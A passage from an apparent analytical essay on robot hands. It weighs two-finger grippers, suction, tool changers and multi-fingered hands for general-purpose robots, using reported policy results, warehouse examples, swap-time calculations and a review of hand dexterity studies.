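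Until someone does this, existing experiments suggest that the loss depends heavily on the task. For moving and tidying things, much of what a robot can learn from people is how to move its arm, which it can do with a gripper. For cards, tongs and syringes, the robot also needs to learn from people's fingers, and with a gripper it probably can't use most of that information. A four-fingered hand of human size, such as the one Boston Dynamics built for Atlas, can still copy the thumb, index, middle and ring fingers directly. Leaving out the little finger therefore probably does less harm than leaving out any other part of the hand, while a misplaced thumb or an oversized palm would distort nearly every grasp the robot copies from film.

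## How far have two-finger grippers got with learned control?

Most of the best-known results in robot learning come from arms with two-finger grippers, each driven by a single motor. These robots have folded towels for paying customers, assembled cardboard boxes, tidied kitchens in unfamiliar homes and opened locks with keys. These results are the strongest evidence that general-purpose robots don't need five-fingered hands, because they show that two fingers are enough for each of these tasks.

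However, Li and colleagues note that current research concentrates on grippers, so grippers would have more successes to show even if hands worked equally well. Li and colleagues also expect grippers to fall short, because two fingers make too few contacts to hold some objects steadily and can't turn an object in the hand or use tools. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence are more optimistic about simple hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue that what has held robots back is a lack of intelligence.

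### Seven numbers per arm

A policy that controls a gripper outputs only seven numbers per arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far apart the fingers are. Two arms need 14 numbers, or 56 if each has a 22-DoF hand instead of a gripper. The extra numbers aren't all equally hard to learn, since fingers often move together, but a wrong movement by any one finger can push the object out of the grasp. Grippers mostly fail in simpler ways, by closing in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

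Examples are also easier to record with a gripper. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Holson writes that a policy usually needs hundreds of teleoperated recordings of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. He finds that operators struggle to do much more with robot fingers than open and close them. In 2008 he worked on a robot with a 22-DoF hand on one arm and a big two-finger gripper on the other, and he ended up using the gripper for most of the tasks he did by remote control.

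Different robots with two-finger grippers can also share what they learn. An instruction to move the gripper to a certain point and open it 4 cm means much the same on any arm, whereas joint angles for a hand with six motors have no direct equivalent on a hand with 22. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a policy that folded T-shirts on two large industrial arms with parallel-jaw grippers, for which the company had no laundry recordings. It had recorded laundry folding on a much smaller two-armed robot, and the large arms had to use different movements. The policy succeeded as often as expert operators who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience but were also folding laundry with those arms for the first time.

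Some policies don't use exactly seven numbers. π0.7, for example, can also command an arm's joints directly, and its training included a label for the type of command. Either way, the gripper adds only one number.

### Putting the gripper in a person's hand

Engineers can have a person use the robot's gripper instead of making the robot's hand more like a person's. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere introduced the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a two-finger gripper that a person holds by a handle and closes with a trigger. A wide-angle camera on the gripper films the fingers and whatever is in front of them. Software works out the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, and measures how far apart the fingers are. The robot has the same fingers and the same type of camera, so the recordings contain the movements it needs and the view it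 will have.

This removes most of the embodiment gap without a human-shaped robot hand. The shape of the fingers, their friction and the camera's view already match, and the software doesn't have to estimate the positions of hidden fingertips. But a person may still move faster than the robot can, or reach into a position that its arm can't. The person also feels the object push back through the handle, a force that many robots can't sense.

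The company Generalist has collected more than half a million hours of data like this, about 24 times as much as the film in *EgoScale*, and its *GEN-1* describes a policy trained first on that data. People recorded the physical activity with cheap wearable devices, which Hashe's *From Folding Boxes to Fixing Vacuums* describes as pincers. The base policy used no robot data. It then needed only about an hour of robot data for each new task to learn both the task and the robot's body.

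Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, reduces the amount of new data even further. Given one recording of a new task, 3 to 12 seconds long, the robot attempted the task without further training. It succeeded 59% of the time across ten tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of recordings per task and ten small updates to the policy, the success rate rose to 83%. The tasks were short and simple, but a person could record each one with a pair of hand-held grippers in the time it takes to do it.

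People who collect data with a pincer on each hand can't easily use scissors or a drill, so they will probably put the pincers aside or do something else. Even a huge dataset may therefore contain few examples of the tasks that grippers do worst. When a policy fails at such a task, the reason may be both that the robot has too few fingers and that the policy had too few examples to learn from.

### Same gripper, better policy

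The best evidence that software was the main limit comes from tests that changed the policy but kept the task the same. When Generalist's robots serviced robot vacuum cleaners, a policy with no earlier training succeeded 2% of the time, the company's November 2025 policy 50%, and GEN-1, from April 2026, 99%. Averaged over this task, box folding and phone packing, the three policies succeeded 19%, 64% and 99% of the time. Better policies removed nearly all of the early failures, so the gripper could not have caused most of them.

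The table gives some of the best results with two-finger grippers. The laundry figures come from *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots could do without human control as of February 2026. The insertion figure comes from eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* and is for a policy that Google DeepMind released in July.

| Developer | Task | Success | Speed | Longest run |
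|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | Fold a box | 99% | 12.1 s | Over 200 boxes |
| Generalist | Pack a phone | 99% | 15.5 s | Over 100 phones |
| Dyna Robotics | Fold napkins | 99.4% | 60% of human speed | 24 hours |
| Physical Intelligence | Fold T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 20% of human speed | – |
| Physical Intelligence | Fold jeans and similar items | 75% | 10% of human speed or less | – |
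| Google DeepMind | Precise insertion | 89.6% | – | – |

Generalist's robots also folded 86 T-shirts and packed 1,800 blocks without help. A robot with a 99% success rate has only about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row, so either the true rate is higher or the company published an unusually good run. The blocks are stronger evidence of a rate above 99%, because at 99% a run of 1,800 would almost never happen, however many times the company tried. But Generalist acknowledges that some tasks did not reach 99%, and that some uses would need a higher rate.

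Box folding has also become much faster. Generalist's previous policy and an early one from Physical Intelligence both took about 34 seconds for the same type of box, nearly three times as long as GEN-1. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* mentions a four-hour video of a later Physical Intelligence policy folding boxes, so Generalist is not the only company with long runs.

Dyna's speed is harder to interpret. Its robot folded about 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, a person took about a minute per napkin, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. Dyna's commercial record is better evidence of usefulness. Over three months, it folded more than 200,000 towels for ten business customers, or about 2,200 a day. 99% passed a quality check, which means about 22 a day failed.

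Physical Intelligence has also tested its policies outside the laboratory. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot at a dry cleaner's worked on its own 92% of the time, and that another robot packaged 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92%, the laundry robot would need a person for nearly 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. By April 2026, π0.7 could fold laundry, make espresso and build boxes about as well as the separate policies the company had trained for each job. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest policies in October for other companies to adapt to their own robots.

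Kitchens are a harder test because every home is different. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025) puts the success rate of an earlier policy, π0.5, at roughly 50% to 80% in unfamiliar homes, depending on the task. The robot could put dishes in the sink, wipe surfaces and store things in drawers. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from about 104 homes. Rivière and Denain report that it did nearly as well in new homes as a policy trained in those new homes, which suggests that unfamiliar surroundings were no longer the main cause of its failures.

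π0.7 can attempt some kitchen jobs that nobody has shown it. When researchers asked it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made several false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person told it what to do step by step, with the same gripper. The researchers then trained a second policy to give these instructions, and the robot could do the job by itself without any new recordings of the movements.

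Grippers can already be quite precise at fine insertion. Google DeepMind's robot has laced shoes at about a quarter of human speed, and a ByteDance robot put laces through eyelets in 83% of attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) uses the same policy, Gemini Robotics 2, to control both two-finger grippers and the five-fingered Sharpa Wave. The hand sealed a zip-lock bag only 40% of the time, but that task differs from the insertion task in the table, so the numbers don't show which device is better. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer version of the policy in November and described it as Google DeepMind's most capable of this type.

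### Who chose the tasks?

Many of these tasks suit grippers. Holson explains that folding towels and T-shirts requires only pinching, pulling and letting go. The robot doesn't need much force, its cameras can show whether it has hold of the cloth, and an error of a centimetre or two doesn't matter. A robot that is excellent at laundry may therefore be poor at other housework.

To find out, Holson published 15 household tasks in September 2025 and offered medals to the first robots to do them. He tried to pick tasks that would be too hard for a robot with cameras, a simple gripper and no sense of touch, so the list was, if anything, biased against grippers. A robot could take up to ten times as long as he did, but it had to work without human control and be filmed without cuts.

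Physical Intelligence soon attempted most of the list with two-finger grippers. The table shows the tasks that Holson thought would require the most from a robot's fingers, with the results from the company's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Task | Expected difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a window with a spray bottle | One strong finger has to move separately | Done |
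| Make a peanut butter sandwich | The knife needs a firm grip | Done |
| Open and use a dog waste bag | Fingertips have to slide the layers apart | Done |
| Turn a key in a lock | The key has to turn within one hand | Done, but not one-handed |
| Peel an orange | Fingertips need both force and precision | Done only with a metal tool |
| Hang a dress shirt | The hand has to fit inside a sleeve | Gripper too wide |

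Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that the company completed 11 of the 15 tasks. That count seems to include the orange task, in which the robot broke the rules by using a tool, so ten is fairer. One of those ten, the key task, was completed in an easier version. Other teams won the medals for entering through a door with a round knob and for rolling matched socks. Holson, who had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" what simple manipulators could do.

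This is the closest thing to an independent test of grippers, and they did very well. The result also contradicts Li and colleagues' general claim that grippers can't use tools. But a medal requires only one success. Physical Intelligence's robot had an average success rate of 52% and completed an average of 72% of each task. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new recordings. A similar policy without the earlier training on robot data never succeeded, so much of the remaining unreliability probably comes from the policy rather than the gripper. Holson warns that even a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

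Rivière and Denain's review is another partial check, because they chose tasks for their economic value and considered the best robot for each, whatever its form. Of their 11 manipulation tasks, they rated only one, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, as ready for commercial use. Laundry, tidying a bedroom and sorting packages worked fairly well in the laboratory. The other seven, including kitchen cleaning, cooking and furniture assembly, were further behind. The main problem they identified was transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, which a better hand would not provide by itself. Their review predates GEN-1 and π0.7, so it understates what robots can do now. They also left out tasks with too few demonstrations to assess, so the review could miss jobs that nobody attempts with a gripper.

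*Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* (Holson) lists 15 harder tasks, several of which target the remaining weaknesses of simple grippers. They include driving a nail with a hammer, finding a page in a paperback while holding it, and sorting five playing cards in the hand. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* describes plans for a set of challenges at a humanoid robotics conference on December 6–9, 2026, with the US standards agency NIST among those involved.

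### Where grippers still fall short

Few studies have a person try the same task with the same gripper, so the best evidence on whether the gripper or the policy caused a failure comes from mechanics and from developers' reports on their own robots.

**Triggers and scissors.** A robot with two grippers can hold a spray bottle in one and squeeze the trigger with the other, so it doesn't need a human-like hand for this. A drill is harder if the other arm has to hold the piece being drilled, because two ordinary fingers can't hold the handle and pull the trigger independently. Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands* shows a robot that avoids this problem by tightening bolts with a power screwdriver in place of its gripper. Loose scissors need a sideways squeeze, so the gripper is probably the limitation there too, though scissors with a stiffer joint might work.

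**Heavy, off-centre tools.** A gripper can hold a light tool, such as the peanut butter knife, firmly enough to use it, but a hammer is harder. If a 0.5 kg hammer balances 25 cm from the gripper, its weight produces a torque of about 1.2 newton-metres, nearly four times what the soft fingertips in the earlier drill example could resist. Wide jaws that touch the handle in two places could hold the hammer with the same squeeze, but would have little grip left over for swinging it. This suggests that the problem is the gripper's shape and strength. More fingers wouldn't necessarily help, since people who controlled Liu and colleagues' robots hammered better with grippers than with four- or five-fingered hands.

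**Turning small parts in the fingers.** A one-motor gripper can't rotate a key freely between its fingertips, so the one-handed key task probably exposes a limit of the gripper. But robots can work around this in several ways. When a washer slipped out of position, GEN-1 sometimes put it down and picked it up again, sometimes pushed it partly into a slot to change its grip, and sometimes used the other gripper. Generalist reports that the training data did not include these recoveries. Physical Intelligence's policy also has a weakness. Rivière and Denain noticed that its robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. The robot was also about five times slower than a person.

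**Reaching into narrow spaces.** Physical Intelligence blames its robot's failure with the dress shirt on the gripper and plans to fix the problem in the next version. The problem is the gripper's size, since a narrower one would still have two fingers. Buttoning the shirt would be a separate test. It is less clear whether a two-finger gripper could wire the inside of a computer. Robots have plugged cables into ports on the outside, but Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted the whole job inside the case. A narrower gripper would help the robot fit between the parts, but the robot would also have to see what it was doing and guide flexible cables through small gaps.

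Some tasks need more hands than the robot has. A cleaning robot from Loki Robotics can carry a rubbish bag out of a building, but it can't close the bag because it has only one arm. A second gripper would probably be enough. Sorting playing cards is hard even with two grippers, because one has to keep several cards under control while the other moves a single card. A person holds the cards with some fingers and slides them with others, so the case for extra fingers is fairly strong here, although a card holder would also work.

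Furniture assembly may also require a third hand, when a robot has to hold two panels together and drive a screw. But current robots fail at it for more basic reasons. The most advanced example that Rivière and Denain found, from the University of California, Berkeley, could position one type of plank, while a person did all the screwing.

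## Can suction cups, specialised grippers and tool changers replace one general hand?

Robots with two-finger grippers already get around some of the gripper's limits by using other equipment, such as a power screwdriver in its place. A robot maker could also give a robot several simple end effectors, each good at part of the work, instead of one hand that does everything. Or a company could buy several kinds of robot, each with a different end effector.

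In *Any-ttach*, Ni, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for exchangeable tools. They suggest that much of the human hand's complexity may exist so that people can make and use tools. A robot that can lock a spatula onto its arm doesn't need fingers to hold the handle. Their system has 15 interchangeable parts, including several kinds of robot finger and everyday tools such as scissors.

### Why suction works so well in warehouses

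The first Amazon Picking Challenge, in 2015, gave each robot 20 minutes to take 12 products off a warehouse shelf. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) reports that the winner, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one using only suction. MIT came second with seven items, using a robot that combined suction with a gripper and a spatula-like fingernail for scooping items from underneath.

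Eight of the nine teams that used suction scored points, compared with five of the 16 that told Correll and colleagues they had used only grippers or hands. None of the teams that brought human-like hands scored. This is weak evidence against hands, because half of all the teams scored nothing and a robot can fail for many reasons other than its hand. Correll and colleagues think the choice of mechanism mostly affected speed.

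Suction has a mechanical advantage, though. A suction cup can pull on an object, so it needs only one exposed face, whereas a pinch needs fingers on two opposite sides. On a crowded shelf, often only one face is exposed. A cup 3 cm across that holds the air inside at half of normal pressure can pull with about 36 newtons, enough to hold up roughly 3.6 kg.

But a suction cup has to seal against the surface. *Design and Development of an automated Robotic Pick & Stow System* (2017) lists a pen, a pencil and a narrow metal dumbbell among the objects a suction cup can't pick up. At the 2015 contest, several robots lifted a paperback by one cover and left the pages dangling. A suction cup also can't do much with an object besides carry it.

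The obvious remedy is to combine suction with a gripper. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, 2016) describes a slim end effector with a suction cup that could turn through 90 degrees and a pinching mechanism for products that were hard to pick up by suction. Both were always available, so the robot never had to stop to change tools.

### Amazon's paddles, hooks and plank

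Amazon's warehouse robots are also highly specialised. The company keeps goods in fabric shelves divided into small compartments, with elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that puts new items into these compartments, a job people do more than 14 billion times a year.

The robot holds the item between two flat paddles with conveyor belts on their inner faces. It pushes the existing contents aside with a thin aluminium plank, then runs the belts to feed the item into the gap. The paddles stay outside the compartment, so they take up none of its space. A separate machine pulls the elastic bands away with a hook, and another turns each item to the correct angle by pressing a foam disc on it and rotating the disc. Hudson and colleagues preferred several specialised machines to fewer general ones because specialised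 machines can work at the same time and each is more reliable at its own job.

Amazon's Vulcan robot had completed over 500,000 stows by 2025. Its designers aimed for it to stow 80% of the items in a warehouse, at 300 an hour. Amazon says Vulcan can pick and stow about 75% of the types of item the company stores, at speeds comparable to its employees'. Vulcan picks items with a suction cup that has a camera beside it. If it can't move an item, it can signal a person to take over.

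People also do part of the work before the robot starts, taking each item out of a plastic box, checking it for damage and setting aside anything unsuitable, such as liquids. One person can feed three robots. If robots took over 80% of stowing everywhere, people would still do about 2.8 billion stows a year.

A better hand wouldn't necessarily reduce that number much. The gripper damages some light boxes because it squeezes everything with the same 80 newtons of force, which is a control problem. Hudson and colleagues also found that a large parallel-jaw gripper can hold most of the items securely.

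### Can Digit change its own hands?

Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, is the best-known attempt to sell exchangeable end effectors on a walking robot. The company's *The Right Tool for the Job* argues that a five-fingered hand would often have to hold a drill, a welding torch or a rivet gun anyway. Attaching the tool directly to the arm lets the robot power it and removes the risk of a failed grip.

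So far, people usually change a robot's tools. In April, *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported that technicians switched Digit's tools and that the robot could not yet do this itself. By August, Agility's engineers had shown Digit swapping one set of hands for another in the laboratory, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). Agility said it planned to introduce automatic changes in the near term.

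Digit 5, which Agility announced in September, has a standard mounting plate that fits tools already on the market. 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026) reports that the robot can switch quickly between jobs such as moving boxes and loading machines, but not whether a person has to help with the switch. Agility plans to give the first customers access in the first half of 2027.

Digit's record doesn't yet show that exchangeable tools make a robot versatile. Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a GXO warehouse in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), but that is only one job. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Tuddenham that customers care more about load capacity and durability than about human-like dexterity, and that a simpler gripper has been ideal so far, but those customers want boxes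 moved. In a laundry demonstration that TechInformed watched, Digit picked up three shirts one at a time, dropped one, and needed about ten seconds before it could try again.

### How a tool changer works

A tool changer has two halves. One stays on the robot's wrist, and each tool has a copy of the other. To pick up a tool from a rack, the arm lowers its half onto the tool's half, and tapered surfaces guide the two together.

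A lock then has to hold the two halves of the tool changer together. Ni and colleagues list two large commercial systems, from ATI and SCHUNK, that use compressed air to operate a steel-ball lock. The air typically drives a piston that forces the balls outwards into a groove in the tool's half. A good lock stays shut if the air supply fails, since otherwise the arm could drop or throw the tool. IndustryArena describes SCHUNK's lock as fail-safe.

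The same movement can make the other connections. Spring-loaded electrical contacts carry power to the tool's motor and data from its sensors, while sealed ports carry air for a suction cup or fluid for a glue nozzle. SCHUNK sells these as add-on modules, so a plain hook can go without them and a powered screwdriver might need only the electrical contacts.

Tool changers can be small and precise. TripleA Robotics' *WINGMAN Cobot Tool Changer system* (2024) lists one that weighs 260 grams, adds 30 mm to the length of the arm and carries 33 kg. It returns a tool to the same position within 0.03 mm, so a robot doesn't have to locate the tip of a locked-on screwdriver each time, as it would if it grasped the screwdriver by the handle.

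Ni and colleagues built a cheaper changer that needs no air supply or extra motor. As the arm pushes down on a tool, the tool's tapered head forces apart two spring-loaded keys, which then snap back beneath the head's shoulders to lock it in place. To release the tool, the arm slides it into a slot in the rack and moves a short way down and up, which raises a collar that pushes the keys apart again. Forces during normal use shouldn't open the lock because the collar moves only when the rack is holding the tool. The robot's existing gripper motor can open and close scissors or tongs.

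The price of a tool changer depends on how many tools the robot has. McMaster-Carr, which sells hand-operated changers to workshops, prices the robot's half and the tool's half separately. If the robot's half cost $1,500 and each tool's half cost $400, a robot with ten tools would need $5,500 of couplings, not counting the tools.

### What a swap costs

The bigger drawback of changing tools may be the time it takes. If a task takes *t* seconds, a swap takes *s* seconds, and the next task needs a different tool with probability *p*, the average time per task is *t* + *ps*. With 20-second tasks and 15-second swaps, a 5% chance of swapping raises the average to 20.75 seconds, which cuts output by about 4%. A 50% chance raises it to 27.5 seconds and cuts output by about 27%.

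Fifteen seconds is a reasonable assumption for a research robot. An earlier version of *Any-ttach* measured an average of 17.0 seconds for its automatic changer, which succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. When the same robot picked up tools with its gripper instead, it took 18.6 seconds and succeeded in 55.6% of attempts. A person picking up the tools by hand took 3.2 seconds and never failed.

| Chance that the next task needs another tool | Output lost with 15 s swaps | Output lost with 3.2 s swaps |
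|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 13% | 3% |
| 50% | 27% | 7% |
| 80% | 38% | 11% |

A factory can keep tool changes rare by grouping tasks that use the same tool. If the robot does 20 tasks with one tool before it needs another, it changes tools for 5% of tasks, even if the factory uses ten different tools. In a kitchen, the order of tasks is harder to change because some must be done at a particular time, such as turning an egg when it is ready.

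If its tasks aren't sorted by tool, a robot swaps tools often even when it uses one tool for most of them. Suppose a household robot uses a gripper for 70% of its tasks and three other tools for 10% each, in random order. The chance that two tasks in a row need the same tool is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. The robot therefore swaps tools for 48% of its tasks and loses about 26% of its output.

A second arm can cut the loss to 13%. If one arm always keeps the gripper and the other keeps the special tool it used last, the robot has to swap only when a task needs a different special tool, which happens for 20% of tasks. But the robot then has to swap tools before it can fold a towel with two grippers.

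How much a tool change slows a robot also depends on the length of the task. A 15-second swap before ten minutes of vacuuming reduces output by only about 2%. Amazon's target of 300 items an hour leaves 12 seconds per item, so the same swap for one item in five would cut output by a fifth. That is a good reason to put paddles, belts and a plank on the same end effector.

These calculations assume that every swap works. At a success rate of 87.5%, a robot that needs three tools to make a sandwich would have a 67% chance of getting all three swaps right on the first try. The 87.5% rate may be imprecise, since it could come from as few as eight attempts, and Ni and colleagues have since redesigned the lock. For a robot that works alone, though, a jammed tool changer could be worse than a dropped tool, because it may leave the arm unusable.

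### Weeks of choosing a gripper

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects to how long specialised grippers take to set up. Factories usually fit a robot with either suction cups arranged for one particular object or a parallel-jaw gripper with fingers made for it. According to Brooks, getting this right can take weeks, and the delay recurs whenever the factory wants to handle something new, whereas human hands "just work."

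Even with a tool changer, somebody still has to design and test every tool in the rack. Ni and colleagues have automated part of this work with software that builds a 3D model of a tool's handle from 82 to 194 photographs, then designs an adapter that fits around it with a gap of 0.75 mm. The software makes it easier to add a new whisk or brush, but it doesn't design a gripper for an unfamiliar engine part.

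Better software has probably done more than better tool changers to weaken Brooks's objection. One policy can now do several quite different jobs with ordinary two-finger grippers, so custom fingers are less necessary than before. Brooks also argues for hands that need very little customisation, not specifically for five fingers. The research he calls for covers cheap mechanisms, durable skin, sensors and learning, but not the number of fingers.

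The variety of objects is a harder problem. A single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million different products. If Vulcan can handle 75% of them, that leaves at least 250,000, and one extra gripper is unlikely to handle them all because they are difficult for different reasons. Amazon can tolerate this because each item is a separate job, so the robot can leave the difficult ones to a person. In a repair, each step can depend on the one before, so a robot that can't undo the clip holding a cover on can't reach the parts underneath.

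Some work also requires holding one object while picking up another. If a mechanic drops a screw while holding a screwdriver, she can tuck the screwdriver into her palm with two fingers and pick up the screw with the others. A robot with a screwdriver locked onto its arm has to use its other arm or swap tools twice, which takes about 30 seconds. One of the better arguments for extra fingers is that they can hold a tool the robot isn't using.

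The robot also needs somewhere to keep its tools. A large humanoid could carry them fairly easily, since six half-kilogram tools weigh 3 kg and Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kg. But a rack on its body has to be within reach and clear of its arms. If the robot leaves the rack ten metres away and walks at one metre per second, each swap takes 35 seconds instead of 15. With a 50% chance of swapping, it would lose 47% of its output.

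A general hand has some of the same drawbacks. It can pick up ordinary tools without couplings or a special rack, but it still has to put one down, pick up another and hold the new one steady. When the early *Any-ttach* robot held tools in its gripper, a spatula rotated between the jaws and dropped an egg, and a fork gradually worked loose while the robot was spearing food. Fingers that wrap around the handle might have prevented both failures. A general hand saves the most time on tasks that people do with bare fingers, because it doesn't need to swap tools.

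### Is a robot with a tool rack general-purpose?

A robot with a fixed set of tools can count as general-purpose, but only if those tools are enough for jobs nobody planned for.

Having a technician change the tools can be practical if changes are rare. A five-minute change once in an eight-hour shift takes up about 1% of the robot's working time, so Digit could move boxes in the morning and load machines in the afternoon without being able to change its own hands. In a home, the robot might need another tool every minute, so it would have to change tools itself.

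A fleet of specialised robots can also cover a wide range of work that no single one of them could do. A warehouse could automate all its work with one machine for lifting, another for stowing and a third for packing. Amazon's robots come close to this for the most common items, but people still do the rest. Fleets suit large sites with enough of each kind of work to keep every machine busy. A household would have to buy several robots that each stood idle for most of the day.

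A robot with exchangeable tools still needs a good default end effector. If the household robot's gripper could do 90% of its tasks instead of 70%, and the three special tools split the rest equally, the output lost to swapping would fall from 26% to 12%. That might justify adding a third or fourth finger, even on a robot with a full set of tools.

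## Do robots with more fingers do more?

Fabisch and colleagues reviewed 125 papers from 2019 to 2025 and recorded what each of 93 robot hands had done. Hands with more fingers had demonstrated more kinds of skill. This finding is fairly solid, though we can learn little from it about five fingers in particular. Hands with more fingers had not clearly shown more control over objects inside the hand. Fabisch and colleagues conclude that in-hand manipulation doesn't benefit from a human-like design, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion.

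### Fifteen kinds of hand use

Fabisch and colleagues sorted the demonstrations with a taxonomy by the roboticist Aaron Dollar. It consists of five yes-or-no questions, which Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, also use as a starting point:

1. Is the hand touching something?
2. Is it gripping the object, as opposed to pushing or supporting it?
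3. Is the hand moving?
4. Is there movement within the hand, so that the fingers move relative to the palm?
5. Does the object slide or roll against the hand?

Five yes-or-no questions about a movement allow 32 sets of answers, but ruling out impossible ones, such as gripping an object without touching anything, leaves 15 categories. Turning a doorknob and writing both involve gripping and moving the hand, but writing also requires moving the fingers relative to the palm, so it belongs to a different category. Because the questions are about the movement rather than the device, they apply to grippers as well as hands.

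A hand's skill breadth is the number of skill categories it has demonstrated, in reality or in simulation. In two of the categories, the fingers move a gripped object within the hand. For these, Fabisch and colleagues also recorded how many of the object's six degrees of freedom the hand controlled.

Breadth here means the number of categories of manipulation a robot can perform, not the range of jobs it can do. A gripper that folds laundry, packs phones and laces shoes does nearly all of this by gripping something and moving the arm, so it might cover only a few categories. A hand that spins a pen and rolls a ball on a table could cover two more without doing any useful work.

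Fabisch and colleagues also gave hands credit for some categories without a demonstration. Every hand got credit for resting and for holding an object still, which doesn't affect the comparison. But only hands with a flat palm got credit for supporting an object on the open hand, and two-finger grippers usually have no palm. Most hands have demonstrated few categories, so this extra one could noticeably change a hand's rank.

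### More fingers, more kinds of skill

Fabisch and colleagues measured each relationship with a rank correlation. For example, they ranked the hands by number of fingers and by skill breadth, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relationship. The table gives the results per hand, combining all the papers that used that hand.

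| Feature of the hand | Skill breadth | Object DoF controlled, with sliding or rolling | Object DoF controlled, without sliding or rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fingers | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Degrees of freedom | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Number of actuators | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Hands compared | 89–93 | 30–31 | 14–15 |

Only the three correlations with breadth are statistically significant. A correlation of 0.44 is moderate, and means that the number of fingers accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking by breadth.

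Hands whose fingers can move sideways also tended to have wider repertoires. If we pick one hand with this ability and one without it at random, the first has the wider repertoire about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The experiments with splinted human hands also suggested that sideways movement is useful.

However, five-fingered hands also tend to have more joints and motors, and Fabisch and colleagues tested one feature at a time. The correlation for fingers could therefore come partly or wholly from the joints. To separate the two, the researchers would need enough hands with many fingers and few driven joints, and enough with few fingers and many driven joints.

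The laboratories may differ as much as the hands. A group that buys an elaborate hand usually wants to show what it can do, while a group with a gripper may be studying cameras or planning and show only one simple task. A popular hand also appears in more papers, so there are more chances to record new categories of skill for it. Fabisch and colleagues say they checked for this by combining the results for each hand, but that adds up the skills from every paper, so it doesn't remove the advantage. Their other analysis is a better check because it treats each paper separately. The correlation with the number of fingers is about the same there, at 0.45, so popularity probably isn't the main explanation.

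The choice of papers may also bias the comparison against grippers. Fabisch and colleagues left out preprints that hadn't been peer reviewed, papers without a citation, and grippers that had shown only simple pinch grasps. They searched in May 2025, before many of the best results with learned control came out, and companies often publish such results on their own websites. However, Fabisch and colleagues argue that untested skills make the true relationship stronger than the one they measured.

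The bigger problem for the question of five fingers is that most of the hands had either two fingers or five, so the correlation mainly compares two-fingered grippers with five-fingered hands. It would look much the same if the third finger provided the whole benefit and the last two added nothing.

Fabisch and colleagues suggest that three fingers may be a good compromise. They cite work in which the three-fingered BarrettHand could reproduce ten of the twelve ways people grasp several objects at once, and could hold tools so that they could be used. Another three-fingered design could pick up cloth, fold it and trace its edge.

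### No effect, or too few hands?

The claim about in-hand manipulation rests on much less data. About 30 hands had moved an object that slid or rolled against the fingers, and about 15 had moved one without it sliding or rolling. If the true correlation were 0.4, a test on 30 hands would fail to detect it about four times in ten, even if it were the only test run.

The result for actuators shows the problem. The number of actuators had a correlation of 0.40 with the number of object movements a hand controlled, slightly higher than its correlation with skill breadth, which Fabisch and colleagues treat as a real effect. The 95% interval for the 0.40 correlation, 0.04 to 0.67, excludes zero. The p-value is about 0.03 before correction for multiple tests and 0.057 after, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The same correlation in 90 hands would have been clearly significant.

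There is some evidence for their view. When they treated each paper separately, the correlations were close to zero. But most papers showed a hand controlling only one to three of an object's degrees of freedom, even when the hand could probably control more. If a laboratory uses a 20-motor hand to turn a ball around one axis, the hand gets a low score because of the experiment the laboratory chose.

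The tests also don't measure how human-like a hand is. They count fingers, joints and motors, and check whether the fingers move sideways. A hand with two opposing pairs of fingers and 16 motors would count as complex, although it looks nothing like a human hand.

Fabisch and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from a few simple hands, such as those that use four motors to move an object in five or six ways, or degrees of freedom. These show that a hand doesn't need many motors, or a human shape, for this kind of control. Extra motors could still help, though, because counting degrees of freedom doesn't measure how far or how fast a hand can move an object. A hand that turns an object 20 degrees in a minute scores the same as one that turns it all the way round in a second. The researchers acknowledge that range of motion would be a better measure, and that complex hands might do better on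 it.

### What hands have done that grippers haven't

*Dexterous Manipulation through Imitation Learning* (2025) describes two-finger grippers as "fundamentally limited" in tasks that require moving an object within the hand. *Physical AI* (2026) attributes this to their fixed contact points. A gripper can often get around the problem with the help of a surface, so the tasks most likely to require a hand are those that need a change of grip in mid-air.

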